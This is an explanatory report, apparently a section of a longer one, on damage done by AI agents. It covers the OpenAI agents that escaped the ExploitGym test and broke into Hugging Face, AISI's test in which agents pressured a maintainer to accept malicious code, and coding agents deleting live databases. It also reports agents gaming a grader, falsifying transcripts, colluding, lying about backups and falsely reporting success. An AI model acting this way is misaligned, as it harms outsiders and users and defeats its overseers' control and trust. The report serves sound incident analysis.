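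He is right about the refrigerators, and his warning also applies to the incident databases, where vague suspicions can become entries. But his essay doesn't address the break-ins at the 100 companies, where researchers could name the models and estimate the cost. Showing that Marcus used a bad example doesn't show that agents are attacking less than Fortune's experts believe. Fortune's two cases and two experts don't establish a growing wave of attacks either. The best support for its headline is the increase in Miessler's dataset from 13 AI-run attacks to 79, though the reservations about published reports apply here too. That increase supports the claim that agents carry out more attacks than they used to, but it doesn't show that total losses have grown as a result.

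Predictions of a catastrophe have much less support. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), published a week before the Fortune article, discusses reports that AI companies were rehearsing for a major cyberattack they expected within 6 to 12 months. Lawson writes that American officials and experts have been giving similar warnings for thirty years, and that the news media treat the rehearsals themselves as evidence of the threat. Those false alarms are a good reason to demand evidence for the next warning, but a weaker reason to expect it to be false, because the earlier warnings did not concern attackers that can work day and night for $4 a target.

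In September, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made a more technical objection to a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had said that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to *AI Security Risks* (Brenner, 2026), Martin replied that this assumed three decades of defences would fail, including segmented networks, monitoring and coordinated action against botnets. He added that nobody had explained how one swarm could seize and keep control of so many different systems, and called the scenario "a thought experiment masquerading as an evidence-based warning". Amodei's deadline falls between about March and September 2027.

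## Two tests in which agents attacked outside organisations

In July 2026, agents attacked outside organisations in two tests, one at OpenAI and one at AISI, though no person had told them to. The attacks were on a far smaller scale than the swarm Amodei described.

### Who noticed the intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of the site's systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to autonomous AI agents, but the company did not yet know whose they were or which model they used. An AI system that sorts the company's security alerts had flagged the break-in. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, after about two and a half days. The company also reported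 the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model when its agents left their test environment and reached the internet.

OpenAI did not realise this until a week after the attack had ended. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led its staff to investigate. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials they had found. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI then understood that the two investigations concerned the same attack. OpenAI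 identified itself publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that one of its teams had already seen agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. It repaired the server and resumed the tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

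### What the agents reached and what harm they did

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and keys for its internal systems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later analysis, which found that five datasets were the only customer content the agents opened. The datasets' names suggest that they held material for ExploitGym or the similar benchmark CyberGym. The agents also read some records of users' searches. Dubach warns that readers often mistake the five datasets for the full extent of the intrusion, although that count covers only customers' files.

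OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other online services.

Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data into a dataset that anyone could see. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. Its disclosure does not include the cost of this work.

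The agents had enough access to do much more damage. Someone with administrator control of part of a site that distributes AI models might have tried to plant malicious code in the models or hold the company to ransom. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, noted that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. The article also reports that most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed. The small loss is therefore weak evidence of how much a thief with the same agents could have taken.

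Safeguards on other companies' models also hampered the defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, the downloadable Chinese model that AISI had tested, which it ran on its own machines.

### The safeguards that were missing

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, and the models it tested refused such requests less often than usual. The agents also ran without the standard instructions OpenAI gives its released models and without the system that reviews agents' actions before they take them. A separate monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, covered many of OpenAI's training runs but not these tests.

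Testers have a good reason to switch off filters, since they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, called OpenAI's testing "totally normal" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). The lack of monitoring is harder to justify, because a monitor that only alerts staff does not lower the model's score.

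OpenAI has since estimated how much the missing safeguards would have helped. It says its usual product software and instructions can make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also says its monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but this estimate is based on the monitoring system it was using in August, after it had studied the attack.

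### The dispute over publicity

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July was headlined "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". It called the incident "unprecedented" and said it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It also included a chart of AI models' results on AISI's simulated networks and encouraged security teams to apply for special access to OpenAI's models. It did disclose that the filters had been off.

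Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" that underplayed what had happened (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). She objected to the word "partnership" because Hugging Face had caught someone attacking it with bots and then learned that the attacker was OpenAI. She wrote that she would have expected someone to go to prison, but that the conversation had instead moved to "model capabilities" and the press was discussing "rogue" models, "not what OpenAI just did".

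Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow for its article *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's disclosure was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". On LinkedIn he wrote that if he had committed a computer crime, lawyers would have written his press release, not his marketing team. He thought the real story was that OpenAI was "being completely reckless with these models". In his view, the company had weakened the models' guardrails, isolated them badly and monitored them too loosely to stop them, then happily used the result for marketing.

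Gebru complained that OpenAI's publicity made an offence look smaller and shifted the blame to the software. Hutchins accused OpenAI of using its own failure as advertising, and put more weight on how it ran the test. Neither claimed that the attack was fake. They differed somewhat on the law, since Hutchins pointed out that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly. Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet.

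Some people on social media went further and dismissed the whole affair. One told the journalist Casey Newton that it was "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Newton, whose fiancé works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, replied in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that this was "ridiculous", because OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had hacked one of its partners, the company had failed to notice for days, and law enforcement had become involved. He also considered an argument he called slightly stronger, that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a serious security failure as proof of its models' power. He doubted that any benefit would outweigh the risk of a model that can't be controlled and might attack other companies.

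Newton is right that the attack was not a stunt. The best evidence is that Hugging Face described it five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, when Hugging Face did not yet know who the attacker was. But his reply to the stronger argument doesn't answer Hutchins. A company can be harmed by an accident and still use the announcement to advertise, and the chart and the invitation to apply for access suggest that OpenAI did. The August reports also support Hutchins on monitoring. In its July announcement, OpenAI credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems and said that its own security team had discovered the activity internally, but it did not mention that its alert came six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

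### What outsiders could confirm

Hugging Face has its own interest in this story, because it promotes openly available models and its account shows one succeeding where commercial models refused to help. Heather Ceylan, head of security at the software company Box, said the story made both Hugging Face and OpenAI look great. Still, few companies would invent a break-in to their own systems, and OpenAI's records match what Hugging Face found in its logs.

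OpenAI also let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the independent evaluator METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but it supplied the AI credits they used for the analysis.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The research model ran about 95% of these agents and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%. OpenAI had told each agent to use only one particular flaw in its assigned program. This detail partly addresses Forlini's complaint that OpenAI did not publish its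 prompt, though the exact wording is still missing. In their written reasoning, agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds and joined in anyway, although a few refused.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the benchmark's answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that it would accept them. The usual explanation, which OpenAI and Hugging Face had both given, was that the agents wanted to steal the answers. The agents had read that ExploitGym checks whether an agent used the intended flaw, but OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

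OpenAI chose the period that the investigators studied, agreed the seven questions with them and could remove confidential information from their report. They say that every important removal is noted in the text. They did not examine how far the break-in went, how well OpenAI's safeguards work, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The count of 41 servers and the hundredfold reduction therefore still depend on statements from the companies and their paid advisers. The investigators also could not run the research model themselves, so they could not test what it would do in other circumstances.

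The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests of whether they could, and the investigators may have missed subtler changes. The security company HiddenLayer has published a separate analysis of traces the agents left behind, but it covers only one day.

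### AISI's incident

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test and stopped the test within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test was comparing two simulated networks, with 122 runs of seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
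|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI had given these agents internet access to download tools, so they did not have to escape. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it despite the pressure. Agents also sent harmful files to real people. One member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, although a few actions had limited effects outside the test. It warned that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, because an alert person prevented it rather than a technical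 barrier.

This was partly because faulty test instructions led the agent, in some runs, to conclude that it could not finish without going beyond its task. OpenAI's agents had been in a similar position, since 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. But in some of AISI's runs, Mythos 5 behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it assumed that models with safety training would not need to be told.

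AISI then searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. When AISI published its report, its analysis had produced mixed results, and it could not yet tell when the agents had understood that their actions were real, or how far they had believed that they were in a fictional exercise. It also could not say how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

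### Why neither incident gives a rate

These incidents provide evidence that no benchmark could have supplied. Nobody had prepared Hugging Face for the agents or planted a way in, and it had a working security team, which AISI's simulated networks lacked. The team stopped the attack, but only after agents had gained administrator access, which is better evidence of how quickly a real company responds than any benchmark score. The agents' failures are also informative, because AISI's test designers could not have predicted what a suspicious maintainer would do. Both incidents also had outside witnesses, since Hugging Face had its own logs and GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, confirmed that AISI's agents had broken its rules.

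These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often agents attack outsiders. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. OpenAI's numbers are even harder to interpret. It launched tens of thousands of agents, and if there were 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. But of the 533 agents that were exchanging messages while the attack grew, over 90% joined in. Since these agents were reading one another's messages, the attack is closer to one event than to 700 separate ones.

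Neither percentage would apply to released products. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never on sale, and OpenAI gave some agents far more computing power than its customers can buy. Customers also rarely give an agent an impossible hacking task with the filters off. The difference between test and commercial conditions is smaller for Mythos 5. AISI says its test conditions do not reflect commercial use, but iTnews reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited customers without the filters built into Fable 5, the version for the general public.

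Companies have since looked for similar cases in their own records. Anthropic found four, all in hacking tests from one outside supplier, in which Claude had been told that it had no internet access when it did. Its search included a review of 9.2 million transcripts, but the rate of such cases should be calculated from only the tests that had this fault, which were far fewer. METR has listed 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The list does not show how often agents had the opportunity and did nothing wrong. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, which would let them repeat a scenario many times and count both outcomes.

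## Damage by agents in ordinary use

In the July tests, OpenAI and AISI had given the agents hacking tasks and switched off the filters. Agents doing ordinary work have also caused their users damage, usually by deleting or disclosing something the work didn't require them to touch.

### Replit and the live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building a web app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. He had declared a freeze on all changes. According to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*, his project's instruction file also told the agent to show him every change and get his permission first. The agent ran a database command anyway and wiped the app's live database, which held contact details for company executives.

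The agent then told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion and that no backups existed. Both statements were false. Lemkin says in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) that he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. A written instruction had been the only protection for the live data. After the deletion, Replit began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

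The customer and the company agree on what happened, including that the data was recovered. But the OECD incident monitor's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), records "permanent data loss".

News reports emphasized the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". That explanation is weak evidence about the cause. The agent had just been wrong about the backups, and a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, in the same way as it writes any other text.

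### PocketOS

A worse case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. In Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder describes how an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and the backups stored with it in a single command.

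The fullest technical account comes from Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. The agent was doing unrelated work when it found an access token on the user's machine. Programs use these tokens to give Railway commands, and this one gave access to everything in the customer's account. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the company's design made the broadest one the easiest to choose. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program's command took effect immediately.

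PocketOS was down for about 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and its staff began rebuilding records by hand. Railway at first seemed unable to help, but within days it had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The company has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs.

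Crane blamed the token and the placement of the backups more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway has an obvious interest in how people divide the blame, but it admits faults of its own, and its account matches Crane's on the main facts.

### Deletions in the autumn of 2026

Similar accidents have continued with newer models. On 4 November, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a University of Chicago law professor who had asked it to renumber pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he recovered the files only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions that Claude could not access. It also reports that in September, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds. The user had told it to change only a test copy,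 but a Windows feature that makes one folder point to another led it to the real files.

An AI agent reportedly deleted a full season of a Swedish television show. The production lost hundreds of days of work and had to postpone the premiere of *The Challenge*, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server and that the backup failed, so the editors had to start again. Both outlets say "reportedly", and the case lacks the kind of confirmation Railway gave for PocketOS. If the reports are right, it is the clearest example of a large, irreversible loss.

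### An attack on a volunteer

A backup does not help when an agent has published something. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a graph-drawing library downloaded about 130 million times a month. jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) quotes a post in which he explains that the project had received so many poor contributions written with AI that it began requiring each change to involve a person who understood it.

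In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib's code, and Shambaugh rejected it under this rule. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about his "gatekeeping" and told him that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib (Willison, 2026). The post, about 1,100 words long, included invented facts. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), Shambaugh describes it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

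The attempt did Shambaugh little lasting harm. He spent hours that day writing a reply, which he says has worked so far. But he was unusually well prepared, because he knew that an agent had written the post and he had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists. A journalist at Ars Technica then covered the story using an AI tool that made up quotations from him, and the site withdrew the article.

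It is less clear how much a person directed the attack. Activity records show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that period. A program was evidently doing the work, but a person could have sent it instructions at any time.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The Shamblog reproduces the statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and usually answered its questions in five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. (One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", apparently because a "not" is missing.)

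The agent ran on OpenClaw, the scaffold also used in the App Store experiment. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "stand down" and to champion free speech. It contained no instruction to harm anyone. The agent could also edit the file, and the operator could not say when some of these lines had appeared.

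In Shambaugh's judgement, there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that no agent was involved. Nobody outside has seen the private messages, and the operator, whose identity nobody can check, had reason to play down their part. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* cited Moltbook, a social network for agents where people had passed off their own posts as AI's.

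Shambaugh thinks it matters little whether the operator ordered the post, because easy, untraceable harassment is a problem either way. But it does affect what would have prevented the post. If the operator did order it, the model's provider could have trained the model to refuse. If not, requiring a person's approval before publication would probably have been enough. The operator also switched between several companies' models, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing.

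### Six agents with email and chat

In the same month, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenClaw agents in a laboratory for *Agents of Chaos*. The agents had their own virtual machines, email accounts and file storage, places in a group chat, and permission to run any command. Four used Kimi K2.5, a downloadable Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, some making ordinary requests and others trying to make them misbehave.

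In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret and later to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she pressed it and twice approved a drastic solution, it reset its own email program and lost access to its mail. This damaged its owner's set-up without ensuring that the password was gone.

Shapira and colleagues describe eleven such cases. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, accepted someone posing as their owner and got stuck in loops that used up computing time. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the machine's state showed it had not. The paper also describes five attempts that failed, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email.

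The study can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because the researchers were looking for failures and say that one example is enough to show that a weakness exists. The agents were also easy targets. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of the paper that they did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. Real users ignore such advice too, but the study did not measure how many.

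The paper is also relevant to the matplotlib case. Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how seldom their agents began anything unprompted. Even an agent told to act independently kept asking for instructions. This is only a weak reason to suspect that Rathbun's operator did more than they admitted, because the scheduled tasks in the study often failed to run until an update on 10 February, and the operator had specifically told Rathbun to set up reminders, answer comments and blog frequently.

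### Routine office tasks in Singapore and Korea

Many of the researchers in Shapira's study were trying to cause trouble. The government AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested what happens when nobody is trying to. Their joint paper, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026), describes 12 everyday tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds, booking flights and writing help pages.

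The agents had to work with records that mixed useful information with secrets. To prepare a welcome email, for example, an agent had to read a departing employee's files, which contained notes for the successor but also passwords and health details. Each institute built its own test software and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task. A fourth model simulated the user and scored the runs. It checked 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task, some on whether the agent did the job correctly and others on whether it handled the data safely.

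None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. Adding the two institutes' counts together gives these results:

| Model | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 130 of 236 runs (55%) | 113 of 231 (49%) | 43 of 236 (18%) |
| B (closed) | 137 of 235 runs (58%) | 179 of 226 (79%) | 95 of 235 (40%) |
| C (downloadable) | 120 of 232 runs (52%) | 99 of 221 (45%) | 51 of 232 (22%) |

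The totals leave out 17 runs that the Singapore institute stopped when they reached a limit. The safety column also leaves out runs in which the agent never reached a step where it could have leaked anything, because an agent could otherwise score well on safety by making little progress on the task.

Agents could complete a task and still mishandle data. In one task, a pushy customer whose laptop was late asked the agent who the supplier was and what the supplier charged. In Singapore's runs, models A and C fully completed this task every time, but none of those runs was fully safe.

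The figures in the last column are low partly because a run that misses a single criterion counts as a failure. The agents met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety criteria, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Some of the failures, such as including a customer's token in an email to a colleague in technical support, would have done little harm.

Baek and colleagues also found that agents falsely reported success. An agent booking a flight said it could see a message confirming payment, but no such message had appeared. It then said it could see the reservation, added two flights to the user's calendar and said the booking was complete. A traveller who trusted it might not have discovered the problem until they reached the airport. In another run, an agent told a customer about the confidential risk flags on their account and then reported that it had not revealed them.

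Both institutes used the same models and tasks but got different results. On Singapore's six tasks, Model B was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs with Singapore's software and 35% with Korea's. The choice of test software therefore affects results here, as it does in hacking tests. The simulated users sometimes invented booking details or began acting as assistants, and in the flight task some agents remarked that the website looked like a test. The automatic scoring seems to have been sound, since people who reviewed a tenth of the runs agreed with it on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in Korea.

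### Two counts of agent failures

Cyera, a company that sells data security products, has published the largest count of these failures. According to *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, its staff screened more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 cases of damage to organisations between September 2023 and May 2026, about ten a month. In 188 of them, agents caused direct harm without any outside attacker. The cases include deleted databases, service outages, unauthorised payments and runaway computing bills.

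The definition of the 188 cases is not entirely clear. In a post for programmers, Cyera describes them as the cases that "hit production", which is not the same as having no attacker. NHI Mgmt Group's *Agent-inflicted damage is reshaping enterprise AI governance* gives part of the breakdown: 137 incidents of real-world damage and 59 involving poor access controls or bypassed restrictions. These add up to 196, more than 188, so the categories must overlap or cover the larger set of 344.

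Many of the reports came from programmers' forums and public bug trackers, where a user may blame the agent for their own mistake. Like the incident lists described earlier, the count leaves out losses that companies did not disclose. Nobody can turn it into a failure rate without knowing how many tasks agents carried out.

A shorter list from the security company Adversa AI is more useful for understanding causes. It describes nine cases in 14 months in which a coding agent destroyed data or disrupted a service, including a roughly 13-hour outage in one region of Amazon's cloud. Users had turned off safety settings in roughly half of the cases. In another case, the agent had inherited an engineer's permissions and got past a rule requiring two people to approve a change. Adversa AI found that the agent's aim was usually sensible, such as clearing out temporary files, and that the damage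 came from details like how the command line interprets quotation marks.

### Access, reliability and the usual precautions

An agent with access to files can do damage by mistake without having the skills that companies advertise, because deleting a folder takes only one command. An agent that fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index could still erase a client's files while attempting one, so a weak demonstration doesn't prove that an agent is safe to use.

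A successful demonstration does not prove that an agent is safe, because disasters can be too rare to show up in a test. If an agent destroys something important once in 10,000 tasks on average, someone who tries it on 100 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing no such disaster. A company that gives it 1,000 tasks a year has almost a 10% chance of at least one.

Skill does play some part in the damage. The PocketOS agent found a token that nobody had given it and worked out how to use it. A weaker agent might have stopped and asked for help. Better agents may make fewer mistakes per task, but their owners are also likely to give them more access and check their work less often. These cases don't show which effect is larger.

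The main reply is that most of the known losses have been small or recoverable, and ordinary permissions would have prevented them. The deletions support much of this. Lemkin, Crane and Baude all got their data back. Replit and Railway responded with separate databases and a delay before permanent deletion, precautions that careful companies already took before AI agents existed. IANS's *AI Agent Erases Company's Data in Seconds* (2026) traces the PocketOS loss to excessive access and fragile backups, and recommends isolating backups and strictly limiting what agents may do without approval.

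But the recoveries depended partly on luck. Crane's backups were lost with the database, and Baude's notes survived because of a Dropbox feature that he had not set up to protect against Claude. The Swedish producers made the same kind of mistake as PocketOS and apparently had no other copy. The size of past losses is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent with the same access could destroy.

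Permissions also prevent deletions better than they prevent disclosures. An agent that renumbers pages doesn't need permission to delete files, but one that prepares a handover has to read the departing employee's notes. If it discloses them in an email, nobody can take that back once the recipient has read it. A company could have a person approve every outgoing message, but that would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

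Employees also delete databases and send emails to the wrong people. Neither Cyera's count nor the Singapore and Korea test compares agents with people doing the same work, so neither shows whether a company would have more or fewer accidents if it gave that work to an agent.

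## What must be measured and disclosed to estimate damage from a capability claim

Damage from attacks is as hard to estimate as damage from accidents, because many of the necessary figures are missing. Writing the estimate as a multiplication shows which are missing and how much each matters.

### Five numbers

For one kind of attacker and one kind of target, the expected damage in a year is

D = N × a × s × u × L

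N is the number of attempts, *a* is the chance of getting access to the target, *s* is the chance that the attack then works against that kind of target, and *u* is the chance that nobody stops it in time. L is the average loss from a successful attack. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Adding up D for every kind of attacker and target gives the total.

D is an average over many possible years. An attack with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage has an expected damage of $10 million a year, even though it causes no damage in almost every year.

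Most of the tests in earlier sections measure only *s*. For example, AISI's first simulated networks gave the agent access and had no defenders, so they could not measure *a* or *u*. A safeguard that makes a model refuse to help lowers N if the attacker gives up, but it may change nothing if the attacker switches to another model.

In this invented example, a ransomware gang replaces an agent that can exploit 3 of the 100 flaws in a benchmark with one that can exploit 30. The gang gets in with stolen passwords. It attacks small firms, which rarely update their software, and large firms, which update quickly.

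| | Small firms, old agent | Small firms, new agent | Large firms, old agent | Large firms, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (N) | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of access (*a*) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance the attack then works (*s*) | 80% | 98% | 3% | 30% |
| Chance nobody stops it in time (*u*) | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Loss per success (L) | $100,000 | $100,000 | $8 million | $8 million |
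| Expected damage (D) | $8 million | $9.8 million | $6 million | $60 million |

At the small firms, the old agent usually succeeded once the gang got in, by using well-known flaws. But 95% of the gang's attempts failed at getting in, and the new agent doesn't supply any more passwords, so damage rises by less than a quarter. At the large firms, the gang often got in but found nothing it could exploit, so the same improvement raises damage tenfold.

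Damage is proportional to each factor, but a tenfold increase in a benchmark score may not increase any factor tenfold. The effect can also differ between targets.

The factors also affect one another. An agent that reduces the resources needed for each attempt will raise N, but many attempts give defenders more warning, which lowers *u*. A gang that needs people to negotiate ransoms can't collect from a thousand victims at once, however many networks its agent breaks into.

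### Marginal risk and defenders' use of agents

Marginal risk is the harm an agent adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. In the example, attacks with the new agent cost small firms $9.8 million, but the firms would have lost $8 million of that without it. The agent therefore added $1.8 million, and blaming it for the whole amount would overstate its effect more than fivefold.

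Defenders can use the new agent too. Suppose the large firms use it to find their weak points and sort their security alerts, which lowers the chance of access from 5% to 2% and the chance that nobody stops the attack from 25% to 10%. Expected damage then falls from $60 million a year to $9.6 million. That is still 60% more than with the old agent, but the difference between firms that have adopted the agent and firms that haven't is now much larger than the difference between the two agents' effects.

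Timing matters for the same reason. The large firms lose about $5 million a month while only the gang has the new agent, and $0.8 million a month once they have it too. A head start of a few months, which Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders by restricting Mythos Preview, could therefore be worth a good deal if they use the time to fix their systems.

In August 2026, AI companies signed an open letter predicting more frequent and more complicated attacks using AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The letter added that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Both statements can be true, but neither shows whether attackers or defenders gain more. The answer probably differs between well-staffed projects such as Firefox and small ones such as curl.

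### Google DeepMind's question about cost

An agent can also increase damage by reducing the resources each attack requires, so that attackers can attempt more of them. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), builds a method around this idea. It divides an attack into seven stages, from studying the target to stealing data or achieving another goal, and assesses which stages have traditionally required the most time, labour and expertise. An agent that speeds up one of these bottlenecks matters more than one that speeds up a stage that already took little effort.

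Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work: 10 to write convincing emails, 60 to find and exploit a flaw, and 30 for everything else. An agent that writes the emails ten times faster saves 9 hours, which lets a gang with a fixed budget make about 10% more attempts. An agent that finds and exploits the flaw ten times faster saves 54 hours, which lets the gang make more than twice as many attempts.

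Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven typical kinds of attack from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to misuse AI, which Google's threat intelligence group had catalogued. They worked with outside organisations to write 50 new challenges aimed at the bottlenecks in those attacks. They compare the collection to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation. Defenders would update the challenges as attackers changed their habits and track which stages of an attack were getting cheaper.

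Rodriguez and colleagues tried the challenges on one of Google's own models, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved 12 of the 50, but that total isn't evidence of what models from late 2026 can do. The model solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and attribution but only 6.25% of those on exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that testers were paying too little attention to evasion and to keeping access to a network. These skills affect *u*, but the best-known benchmarks of 2026, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, still measure exploits.

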